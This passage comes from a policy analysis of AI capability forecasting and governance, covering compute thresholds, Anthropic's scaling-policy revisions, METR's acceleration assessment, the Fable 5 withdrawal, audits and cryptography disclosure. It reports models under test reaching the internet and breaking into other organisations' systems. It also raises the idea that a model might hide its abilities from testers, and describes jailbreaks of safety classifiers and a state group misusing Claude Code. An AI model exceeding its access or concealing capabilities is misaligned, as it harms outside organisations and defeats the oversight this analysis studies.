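The laws have partly allowed for this by counting compute used after pretraining. Heim and Koessler had advised against counting it because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the total. Apart from one small robotics model, the largest addition they knew of was 14 percent. Counting it looks wiser now that reinforcement learning takes a growing share of compute, but it also makes the total harder to know in advance, because a developer may extend this later training if the results are good.

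None of the three thresholds counts the compute used to run a finished model, although that compute can also make the model much more capable. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a threshold that included it would depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself. Before training, a developer can't know how people will use the model, so the threshold would lose its main practical advantage.

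Caputo also wrote that scaling laws let regulators roughly predict what kind of advance a new model will be. That overstates what scaling laws can predict, even while pretraining drives progress. If the speculative estimate of 10^27 FLOP for Mythos Preview is right, the EU's and California's thresholds would both have flagged the model during training, but a regulator could not have learned from either one to test its hacking skills first.

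## Capability thresholds and safety margins in company frameworks

Regulators can use a compute threshold to identify large models, but someone still has to test each model and decide which safeguards it needs. The leading developers do most of this under safety frameworks they write themselves. The frameworks are based on capability thresholds, levels of ability set in advance at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards.

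Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. The revisions show which parts of the method the company found it could and could not specify in advance.

### From threshold to safeguard

The method has four parts:

1. The developer describes a dangerous ability and the safeguards it would call for.
2. It tests its models at intervals to see how close they are.
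3. It keeps a safety margin, so that no model crosses the threshold before the next test or before the safeguards are ready.
4. It finishes the safeguards before a model crosses.

Describing the ability takes no forecast. Choosing the margin does, because its size depends on how fast the models are improving.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. A model that reached it needed "ASL-3" protections against misuse and against theft by non-state attackers. Another threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. For this threshold, the company also set an easier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours.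 If a model failed the checkpoint, the company could assume it had not reached the threshold.

Anthropic tested models in two stages. It first did a quick check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. A model met this standard if its results on automated tests in risky areas had improved as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would improve them, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic counted those improvements in calendar time because it had no more precise measure of their effect.

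In the full assessment, Anthropic then had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". If it could not, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. It did so with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, applying the ASL-3 protections without having established that the model needed them.

This rule works well even when forecasts are poor, since a mistake usually leads to unnecessary protection rather than an unprotected dangerous model. But it works only if the stronger protections exist. Anthropic left the safeguards for its next weapons threshold to a future update and promised to describe them before training or deploying a model that reached it. To keep that promise, the company has to know before training that a model will reach the threshold, and no developer has a published record of making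 such forecasts.

### How long a margin lasts

If a margin is a multiple of effective compute, the time it buys is

months = 12 × log M / log g

where M is the margin and g is the growth in effective compute over a year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an illustration in which compute and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a year, so g is 9. A fourfold margin then lasts 7.6 months. If the rate of progress doubles, one year brings two years' growth. That makes g equal to 9 × 9, or 81, and the margin lasts 3.8 months.

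The fourfold figure in version 2.2 was a trigger for testing, not a margin. But a margin has to be at least as large as the growth allowed between tests, or a model could cross the threshold undetected. Anthropic's original policy had a sixfold buffer. If a developer tests after every fourfold rise and keeps a sixfold buffer, a model that only just passes one test may be within a factor of 1.5 of the threshold by the next. If growth is ninefold a year, the developer then has 2.2 months to get the safeguards ready.

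It is more useful to calculate the margin from the time needed to put safeguards in place. The table uses six months, about as long as OpenAI spent working on GPT-4's behaviour before releasing it. It then adds room for a jump like Claude Mythos Preview's in hacking, which was about seven months ahead of the trend. At ninefold growth a year, seven months of progress is a factor of 3.6.

| | Ninefold growth a year | 81-fold growth a year |
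|---|---|---|
| Time a fourfold margin lasts | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Margin needed for six months of work | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| Margin needed for the work and the jump | 11-fold | 32-fold |

A jump of that size would use up nearly all of a fourfold margin even at the ordinary rate, leaving about two and a half weeks. A 32-fold margin would be enough for the same jump at the faster rate, but if progress turned out to be ordinary, the developer would have imposed its safeguards 19 months early. Few companies would accept that for every threshold, and customers would lose legitimate uses of the model.

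Safeguards can also take longer than six months. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal on 19 February 2026 of finding more ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic finished on 6 October, about seven and a half months later and almost three months ahead of its target. A fourfold margin would barely have covered that period at ninefold growth a year, and would have covered only half of it at 81-fold.

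To say that a model is a factor of four short of a threshold, a developer also has to know how much effective compute the dangerous ability will take, and nobody can measure that well. A model that fails every attempt at a ten-step attack may need twice as much effective compute to succeed, or fifty times as much. Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024 for roughly this reason, writing that the science of evaluation was not "mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer".

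### From tests to arguments

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. It now says it cannot give much detail in advance about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards the model will need. Instead, it asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low. At the basic weapons threshold, for example, a developer should argue convincingly that its products, or its models if stolen, will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

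Anthropic publishes these arguments in Risk Reports every three to six months. An argument can draw on any evidence, including trials with people and records of attempted misuse, and it remains useful even after models get full marks on a test. However, an argument has no pass mark, and Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's first Risk Report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately.

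A safety argument needs some foresight too, because it has to hold until the next one. Over three to six months, effective compute would grow by a factor of 1.7 to 3 at the ninefold annual rate, and by 3 to 9 at the 81-fold rate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its case on misaligned models. The policy partly covers this by requiring an extra analysis within 30 days if Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed in public.

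Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives competition as the main reason for the rewrite, and difficulty with prediction as another. The older policy had committed the company to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the world could become less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It therefore separated what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

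The timing is also evidence that surprise was not the only cause. Anthropic abandoned the fixed buffer about 18 months before it announced Mythos Preview, and the rewrite also preceded the announcement.

### A threshold on the speed of progress

One threshold in the new policy works differently from the others. It concerns AI that automates AI research, which could bring on every other dangerous ability faster than anyone had planned for. Anthropic will consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It will also consider it crossed if progress itself speeds up dramatically, under these conditions:

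- Anthropic observes or expects AI abilities overall to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

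Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's illustration, doubling the rate turns ninefold yearly growth into 81-fold. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in a year instead of three times, which is three years' improvement in one. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) adds that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter about equally, tripling the rate of improvement with the same experiments takes nine times the labour. Good ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra roughly estimates that a speed-up of about tenfold is now needed. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

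Anthropic checks whether its models have departed from the trend line and treats a large enough departure as a warning. It doesn't extend the trend to predict when an ability will appear. This check doesn't require knowing which ability is coming next, so it suits AI, whose particular skills are hard to predict.

An alarm for a doubling in the rate of progress may go off late. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the old rate was about 15.5 points a year, and Mythos 5's score was uncertain by about 4 points either way. If the rate doubled, new models would pull ahead of the old trend by 15.5 points a year, so the gap would take about three months to reach 4 points. A fourfold safety margin lasts only 3.8 months at the doubled rate. Scores from several models would reduce the uncertainty, but the company would have to wait for those models.

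A rule based on how much faster researchers are working could trigger earlier than one based on overall progress, because their work has to speed up several-fold before overall progress doubles. But the evidence of that speedup comes largely from staff reports of the kind METR distrusts.

### How Anthropic came to declare the threshold met

The threshold's wording allows for this delay by including acceleration that Anthropic "expects" as well as what it observes. The company ended up relying on that word, as Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, which follows successive versions of the documents Anthropic filed for its stock market listing:

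- On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred in the past. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current ones.

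The day before, Anthropic had written in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the research is heading. But the threshold was supposed to work without a forecast, and in this case a forecast triggered it. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when.

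### METR's assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined acceleration that had already happened, is the most detailed outside check on such a threshold so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, until 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

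On Anthropic's index, scores since October 2025 had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier progress had been understated or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

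METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, and that share matters under the policy's wording. As a rough calculation, if progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, progress without AI would run at about 1.18 times the old rate. AI therefore makes progress about 1.6 times as fast, well short of double. At the top of METR's interval, 2.8, the same calculation gives just over 2. The AI Futures Project estimates AI's contribution at 1.7, close to the lower result.

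People who know the evidence well have disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed. Cotra, who did not take part in the assessment, thought it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had by 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's August report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. Even so, most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by July.

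METR's interval is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If Anthropic had written the threshold only as a number, small choices in the analysis would have determined whether the company had crossed it. The extra conditions about causes and future acceleration make the threshold more meaningful, but they leave more to judgement.

Readers can't check that judgement. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a serious reason when the danger in question is rapid AI progress, but the redactions also serve Anthropic's competitive interests.

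Public data would have given a weaker signal. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the data from released models alone could still be read as a single step up at Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in the rate. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A warning based only on public models would therefore come later than one based on the company's internal data. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

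### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU's code

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for each kind of danger it tracks. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. That is why OpenAI restricted its own staff in August 2026 in response to preliminary evidence about Astra's hacking ability.

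OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement also uses the speed of progress, but is much harder to reach than Anthropic's threshold. It requires either an AI agent better than human research scientists or a full generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At five times the ordinary rate, a fourfold margin would last about a month and a half. Safeguards that began at that point would come far too late, so the framework has to rely mainly on its High level, which OpenAI defined as the equivalent of giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

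Google DeepMind built the safety margin into its tests. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, and the first version, from May 2024, added early-warning tests. Reaching the pass mark on these tests was meant to show that a model might reach a critical level before the next round of testing. The company aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute, which takes almost ten months if effective compute grows ninefold a year, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. A pass mark is easier to apply than a multiple of effective compute, but choosing it still requires an estimate of how quickly scores will rise between rounds.

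The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires an explicit forecast. Companies that sign its safety chapter divide each serious risk into tiers and must estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

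These estimates are unlikely to be accurate at first. An estimate based on the hacking trend would have been about seven months late for Mythos Preview. But the duty produces dated forecasts that a regulator can compare with what happened. If a company's estimates are repeatedly half a year late, the regulator has grounds to ask for a wider margin. The estimates don't cover abilities that no tier describes.

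### Who moves the threshold, and what happens when a company crosses it

Critics of voluntary frameworks worry that a company can change its thresholds as its models approach them. Anthropic's changes to its threshold for automated research give this worry some support. In February 2026, the threshold was a model that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July. The July version excludes cases where AI greatly speeds up progress but other factors slow it enough to keep the overall rate flat. Anthropic explains that it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that in such cases the flat trend might simply continue. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

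Anthropic's record also shows openness. The company publishes every change, let METR see private data, and declared the threshold met four months after revising it, when many researchers at METR and Anthropic had doubted that its July models qualified. Still, Anthropic had the authority to decide whether the threshold was met, and a less forthcoming company could have waited.

A second criticism is that crossing the threshold triggers too little action. Anthropic's plans for that point include logging all critical development work, using AI to search the logs for security threats and misbehaviour by people or models, and doing ambitious security research. They also included an improved search for ways around its safeguards, which was finished five weeks before the announcement. If that work had taken until its January target, it would have finished seven weeks after the announcement. The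 method therefore worked roughly as intended, at least for this safeguard.

Anthropic describes its roadmap goals as public targets rather than hard commitments, and the policy doesn't require it to stop training. After the November announcement, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications", according to Zinner. The policy does require outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. Since Anthropic based its announcement on future models, it isn't clear that any existing model triggers that requirement.

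Anthropic commits to delaying development in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. If it clearly leads in highly capable models, it will wait until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its close rivals can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It makes no such commitment if a close rival has weak safeguards, and it cites this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy.

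The argument has force, because a company that pauses alone doesn't stop the others and loses whatever influence it has. But every developer can make the same argument about its rivals, and then none of them is bound. Anthropic recommends that outside bodies decide which safety arguments are good enough for all frontier developers. In effect, it is asking for regulation that would make its promises depend less on its rivals.

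The policy also leaves Anthropic free to pause when it isn't required to. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry to improve models more slowly (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause gives the company more time to build safeguards against misuse by customers, but it gives less protection against automated research, because the models that do that work are already running inside the company.

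## Measures that work without a forecast

A safety margin is only as reliable as the forecast it is based on, but governments and companies also have measures that take effect once there is evidence of a danger. These measures can work even when a model turns out to be better at hacking than anyone predicted, as long as people act fast enough.

### The timing condition

A measure of this kind works only if

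time to detect + time to respond < time until serious harm

Response time is measured from when someone who might misuse an ability first has access to it, or when a model could first do damage by itself. Suppose a gang finds a way to make a chatbot write ransomware and needs six weeks to attack a hospital with it. If the developer notices after two weeks and closes the gang's accounts the next day, the hospital is safe. If it notices after seven weeks, the attack has already happened, and closing the accounts quickly can't prevent it.

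| Measure | What triggers it | Who acts | Rough speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | A finished model | Developer, government testers | Days to weeks |
| Restricted access | Worrying test results | Developer | Immediate |
| Monitoring after release | Suspicious use | Developer | Hours to weeks |
| Incident reporting | A known incident | Developer, then regulator | One to 15 days |
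| Outside audit | A date in the calendar | Auditor | Months |
| Liability | Harm | Courts | Years |
| Withdrawal of a model | An order, or the developer's own decision | Government, developer | Hours, if the developer hosts it |
| Stronger defences | Nothing in particular | Everyone at risk | Months to years |

These measures partly address the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe in the International AI Safety Report. A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may impose rules that prove useless or harmful, but if it waits for firm evidence, the danger may arrive while society is unprotected. Setting up a measure in advance and using it only when something happens keeps the early burden low, though somebody still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

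### Restricted access and Project Glasswing

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview before any customer had it, so it could restrict access from the start. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software could use the model to find and fix flaws in that software. Anthropic wanted to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model before releasing any model this capable to the public.

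Finding flaws was much faster than fixing them. According to Anthropic's first update on the project, by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, mostly in their own software. Anthropic had also reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source programs, who had fixed 75. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

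At the rate of 75 fixes in the six and a half weeks since the launch, fixing all 530 would take more than ten months. The true rate was probably higher, since many maintainers had only recently received the reports and some fix flaws without announcing it. Companies working on their own code were much faster, using an Anthropic tool running a weaker, public model to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

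The time available was also short. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that it expected many rivals to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already come close to an early version of Mythos Preview that spring. Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the project, including power, water and healthcare providers.

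An older convention for disclosing software flaws makes the timing harder still. People who find a flaw usually keep it secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a fix becomes available, so that users have time to update. This works when few others are likely to find the same flaw, but an attacker with an equally good model could find it during those 90 days.

Outsiders could not easily judge how well the project was working. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details. Anthropic said it withheld them because details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. Both points are fair, and an auditor with confidential access could have checked Anthropic's claims without making the details public.

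Developers have since made staged access a regular practice. In September OpenAI said it would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In October Anthropic began offering security professionals three levels of access to its most capable models. Staged access requires no forecast, but the developer must know which abilities to hold back, so an ability that testers missed would be released with the rest of the model.

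### Withdrawing Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Trusted partners got Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, and the public got Claude Fable 5, which has strong ones. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block conversations when a request or an answer looks like harmful hacking. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it had not yet built safeguards good enough for such a release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. Testers, including the US government and AISI, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of hacking help.

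Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, whether inside or outside the country. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed the order, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, which described it as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

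The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could write the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the method more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

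On 26 June the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, Fortune (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in a post on X. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government asked OpenAI in the same period to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

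The case shows that a government can have a hosted model withdrawn worldwide almost at once. It gives less reason to trust governments' judgment about when to do so. If Anthropic's account is right, the government acted over something people could already do with older models. Defenders lost Mythos 5 for two weeks when they had more flaws than they could fix. However, most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in getting its product back.

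Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". But it supported giving the government a power to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score a jailbreak by four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools allow
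- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could discover it.

A government could use such scores to match its response to the danger. A narrow jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools might call for a better classifier within two weeks, while a universal one might justify withdrawing the model the same day.

### Monitoring and incident reports

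Monitoring lets a developer stop one user without cutting off everyone else. For Fable 5, Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it can investigate jailbreaks after they happen.

Goemans and colleagues mention a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex harness around Anthropic's Claude Code. In its November 2025 report on the campaign, Anthropic said it had spent about ten days mapping the operation after noticing it, closing accounts as it found them. Monitoring limited the damage but did not prevent it, as the group had tried to break into roughly 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases.

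Developers also have to monitor models they are still testing. In July 2026 OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI later reported that it could have reacted sooner to prevent this. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta has disclosed a similar incident.

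Incident reports help other developers and regulators prevent similar incidents. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. These deadlines start when the developer discovers or identifies the incident, so they don't speed up detection.

Incident reports are most useful when a small accident comes before a large one. But California's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or an actual catastrophe, so a developer might not have to report a near miss such as the Hugging Face hack. A law meant to give early warning should cover near misses, and could let developers report them confidentially to encourage honesty.

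### Audits and the White House accord

An audit checks whether a company's precautions work, so the auditor doesn't have to know which ability will appear next. This is the main idea behind the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI), which the president signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

The accord gave no dates. The companies agreed on some in December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company has committed to the following:

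- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release. The company has to announce a plan for these by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. The company has to form it by 31 December.
- An outside auditor does an independent check. The company has to hire one by 31 December.
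- An independent committee of the board oversees all this. The companies "will aim" to have it meet by 31 January, in the words of the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Including training is a strength because it covers models that a company never releases. But the accord creates no legal duties, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The companies also have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so auditors may at first have no agreed standard to check against. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks and covered one question. An audit of that length starting on 31 December would end in mid-March, by which time a company may have a new model.

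Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Until then, a company can ignore a bad audit and risk only damage to its reputation.

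### Liability

Liability means that a company has to pay for harm it causes. Because courts take years, liability can meet the timing condition only by giving the company a reason to be careful beforehand. This leaves forecasting to the company, which usually knows more about its own models than the regulator does.

That incentive weakens for the largest harms. A company worth $500 billion might release a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage would be $5 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss would be only $500 million. It would have a financial reason to spend only a tenth of what the risk warrants. Compulsory insurance could raise the amount available to victims, though an insurer would face the same forecasting problem. Victims also have to prove which model caused the harm, which is difficult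 if an attacker used several.

### The cryptography disclosure

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps bank transfers, passwords and private messages secret. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them separately in the preceding months, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they existed long before anyone trained these models.

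The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. Three days later the companies confirmed that the weaknesses existed but withheld their methods. They said the public faced no immediate threat.

By contrast, Anthropic could openly explain an earlier discovery because it didn't affect any system in use. In July, the company's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES.

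Measures that work without a forecast did well here, partly through luck. Cryptographers had designed post-quantum standards because they feared that quantum computers would one day break the older methods. The standards also protect against the new weaknesses, because they rest on different mathematics. According to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), the episode has made the ability to switch algorithms a better measure of readiness than confidence in any single algorithm.

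The response will still take months. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to switch their systems to post-quantum cryptography and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that American, British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies have called for a faster switch. Organisations with fewer engineers will probably take longer than AI companies.

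It is already too late to protect some secrets. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now, and that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later. Under a rule devised by the cryptographer Michele Mosca, some data will be exposed if the number of years it must stay secret, plus the number of years the switch to new encryption will take, exceeds the number of years until an attacker can break the old encryption. If medical records must stay private for 20 years and an attacker will be able to break the old encryption in 10 years, even an instant switch is too late, because copies already made keep the old encryption.

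Partial disclosure also has drawbacks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets. Other governments and criminals also learn from the announcement that there is something to find. But millions of organisations can't replace their encryption in secret, so the companies and the government could not have kept quiet for long and still protected people.

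### Stronger defences in society

All the measures so far depend on somebody noticing a particular model, user or flaw. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, assumes that dangerous abilities will spread anyway. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm that follows when a given ability has spread to a given extent, and divides this into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them, and remedying the damage. For ransomware attacks on hospitals, a government could pursue the gangs, pay for faster software updates, and make sure that doctors can work from backups while the computers are down.

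Adaptation is a cycle in which people assess the risks, develop responses and put them into practice, then begin again. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to do this. They present it as a complement to controls on AI development, which become harder to apply as more developers can build advanced systems and which also hinder useful applications.

Some defences work without a forecast of any specific AI ability. Anthropic's May update recommends requiring a second proof of identity at login, keeping full logs, and tightening default settings, because these measures help even if a particular patch comes late. A hospital with good backups can recover from an attack whether a person or a model carried it out.

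In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think changes in people and organisations will determine how fast its effects arrive. If they are right, society has more time than the models' test scores suggest.

That argument works better for some harms than for others. A bank may take years to reorganise its work around AI, which delays any harm from relying on AI too much. A small gang of hackers can adopt AI without that delay, but the hospitals and water companies it attacks are slow to change. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that defenders had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signatories sell security products, but the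 slow progress on open-source flaws supports the warning.

### Where no response is fast enough

A developer can switch off a hosted model, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. Once a model's weights (its parameters) are public or stolen, anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer can no longer monitor users or close their accounts, and users can remove the safeguards. The Centre for Future Generations, in *Why we should regulate AI before development*, says removing them can cost as little as $200. It cites the unintended spread of Meta's LLaMA as an example of a developer losing control of its weights. Testing can help only if it finds the danger before the weights get out, because after that the main protection left is stronger defences.

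Other harms spread too quickly for a response to prevent them. Suppose a new disease doubles its cases every four days and health officials take 20 days to detect it and respond. Cases will have grown 32-fold by the time they act. Better monitoring that cuts the delay to 8 days would limit the growth to fourfold but wouldn't prevent it. No later response can undo a death, or the theft of a secret once someone has read it.

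Measures tied to a public release also miss models that a company uses only internally. The incidents at Hugging Face and elsewhere happened during testing, so withholding those models from customers would not have prevented them. Monitoring and audits can cover internal models, but only if the company allows it or the law requires it.

### The case for precaution before training

These limits are the best reason to act before a model exists, starting with security against theft. CFG goes further and wants governments to define which systems are too risky to build, require guarantees of safety before development, and cooperate internationally to reduce competitive pressure. It adds that a sufficiently advanced model might recognise a test and hide what it can do, in which case even testing before release would come too late.

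The main reply is that a government that can't identify the dangerous run in advance has to delay many harmless ones, along with their benefits. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. If Anthropic had postponed training Mythos Preview, those flaws would probably have stayed in the browser longer.

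Anthropic and OpenAI, which both profit from continuing their research, also object in their joint statement that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. The argument has some force for cryptography, where the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone looks for them. It has less force if the adversary's easiest route is to steal the finished model, since slowing research would leave them without a model to steal.

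How much a forecast matters depends on the cost of the precaution. A precaution is worth taking, on average, if

p > c / (r × L)

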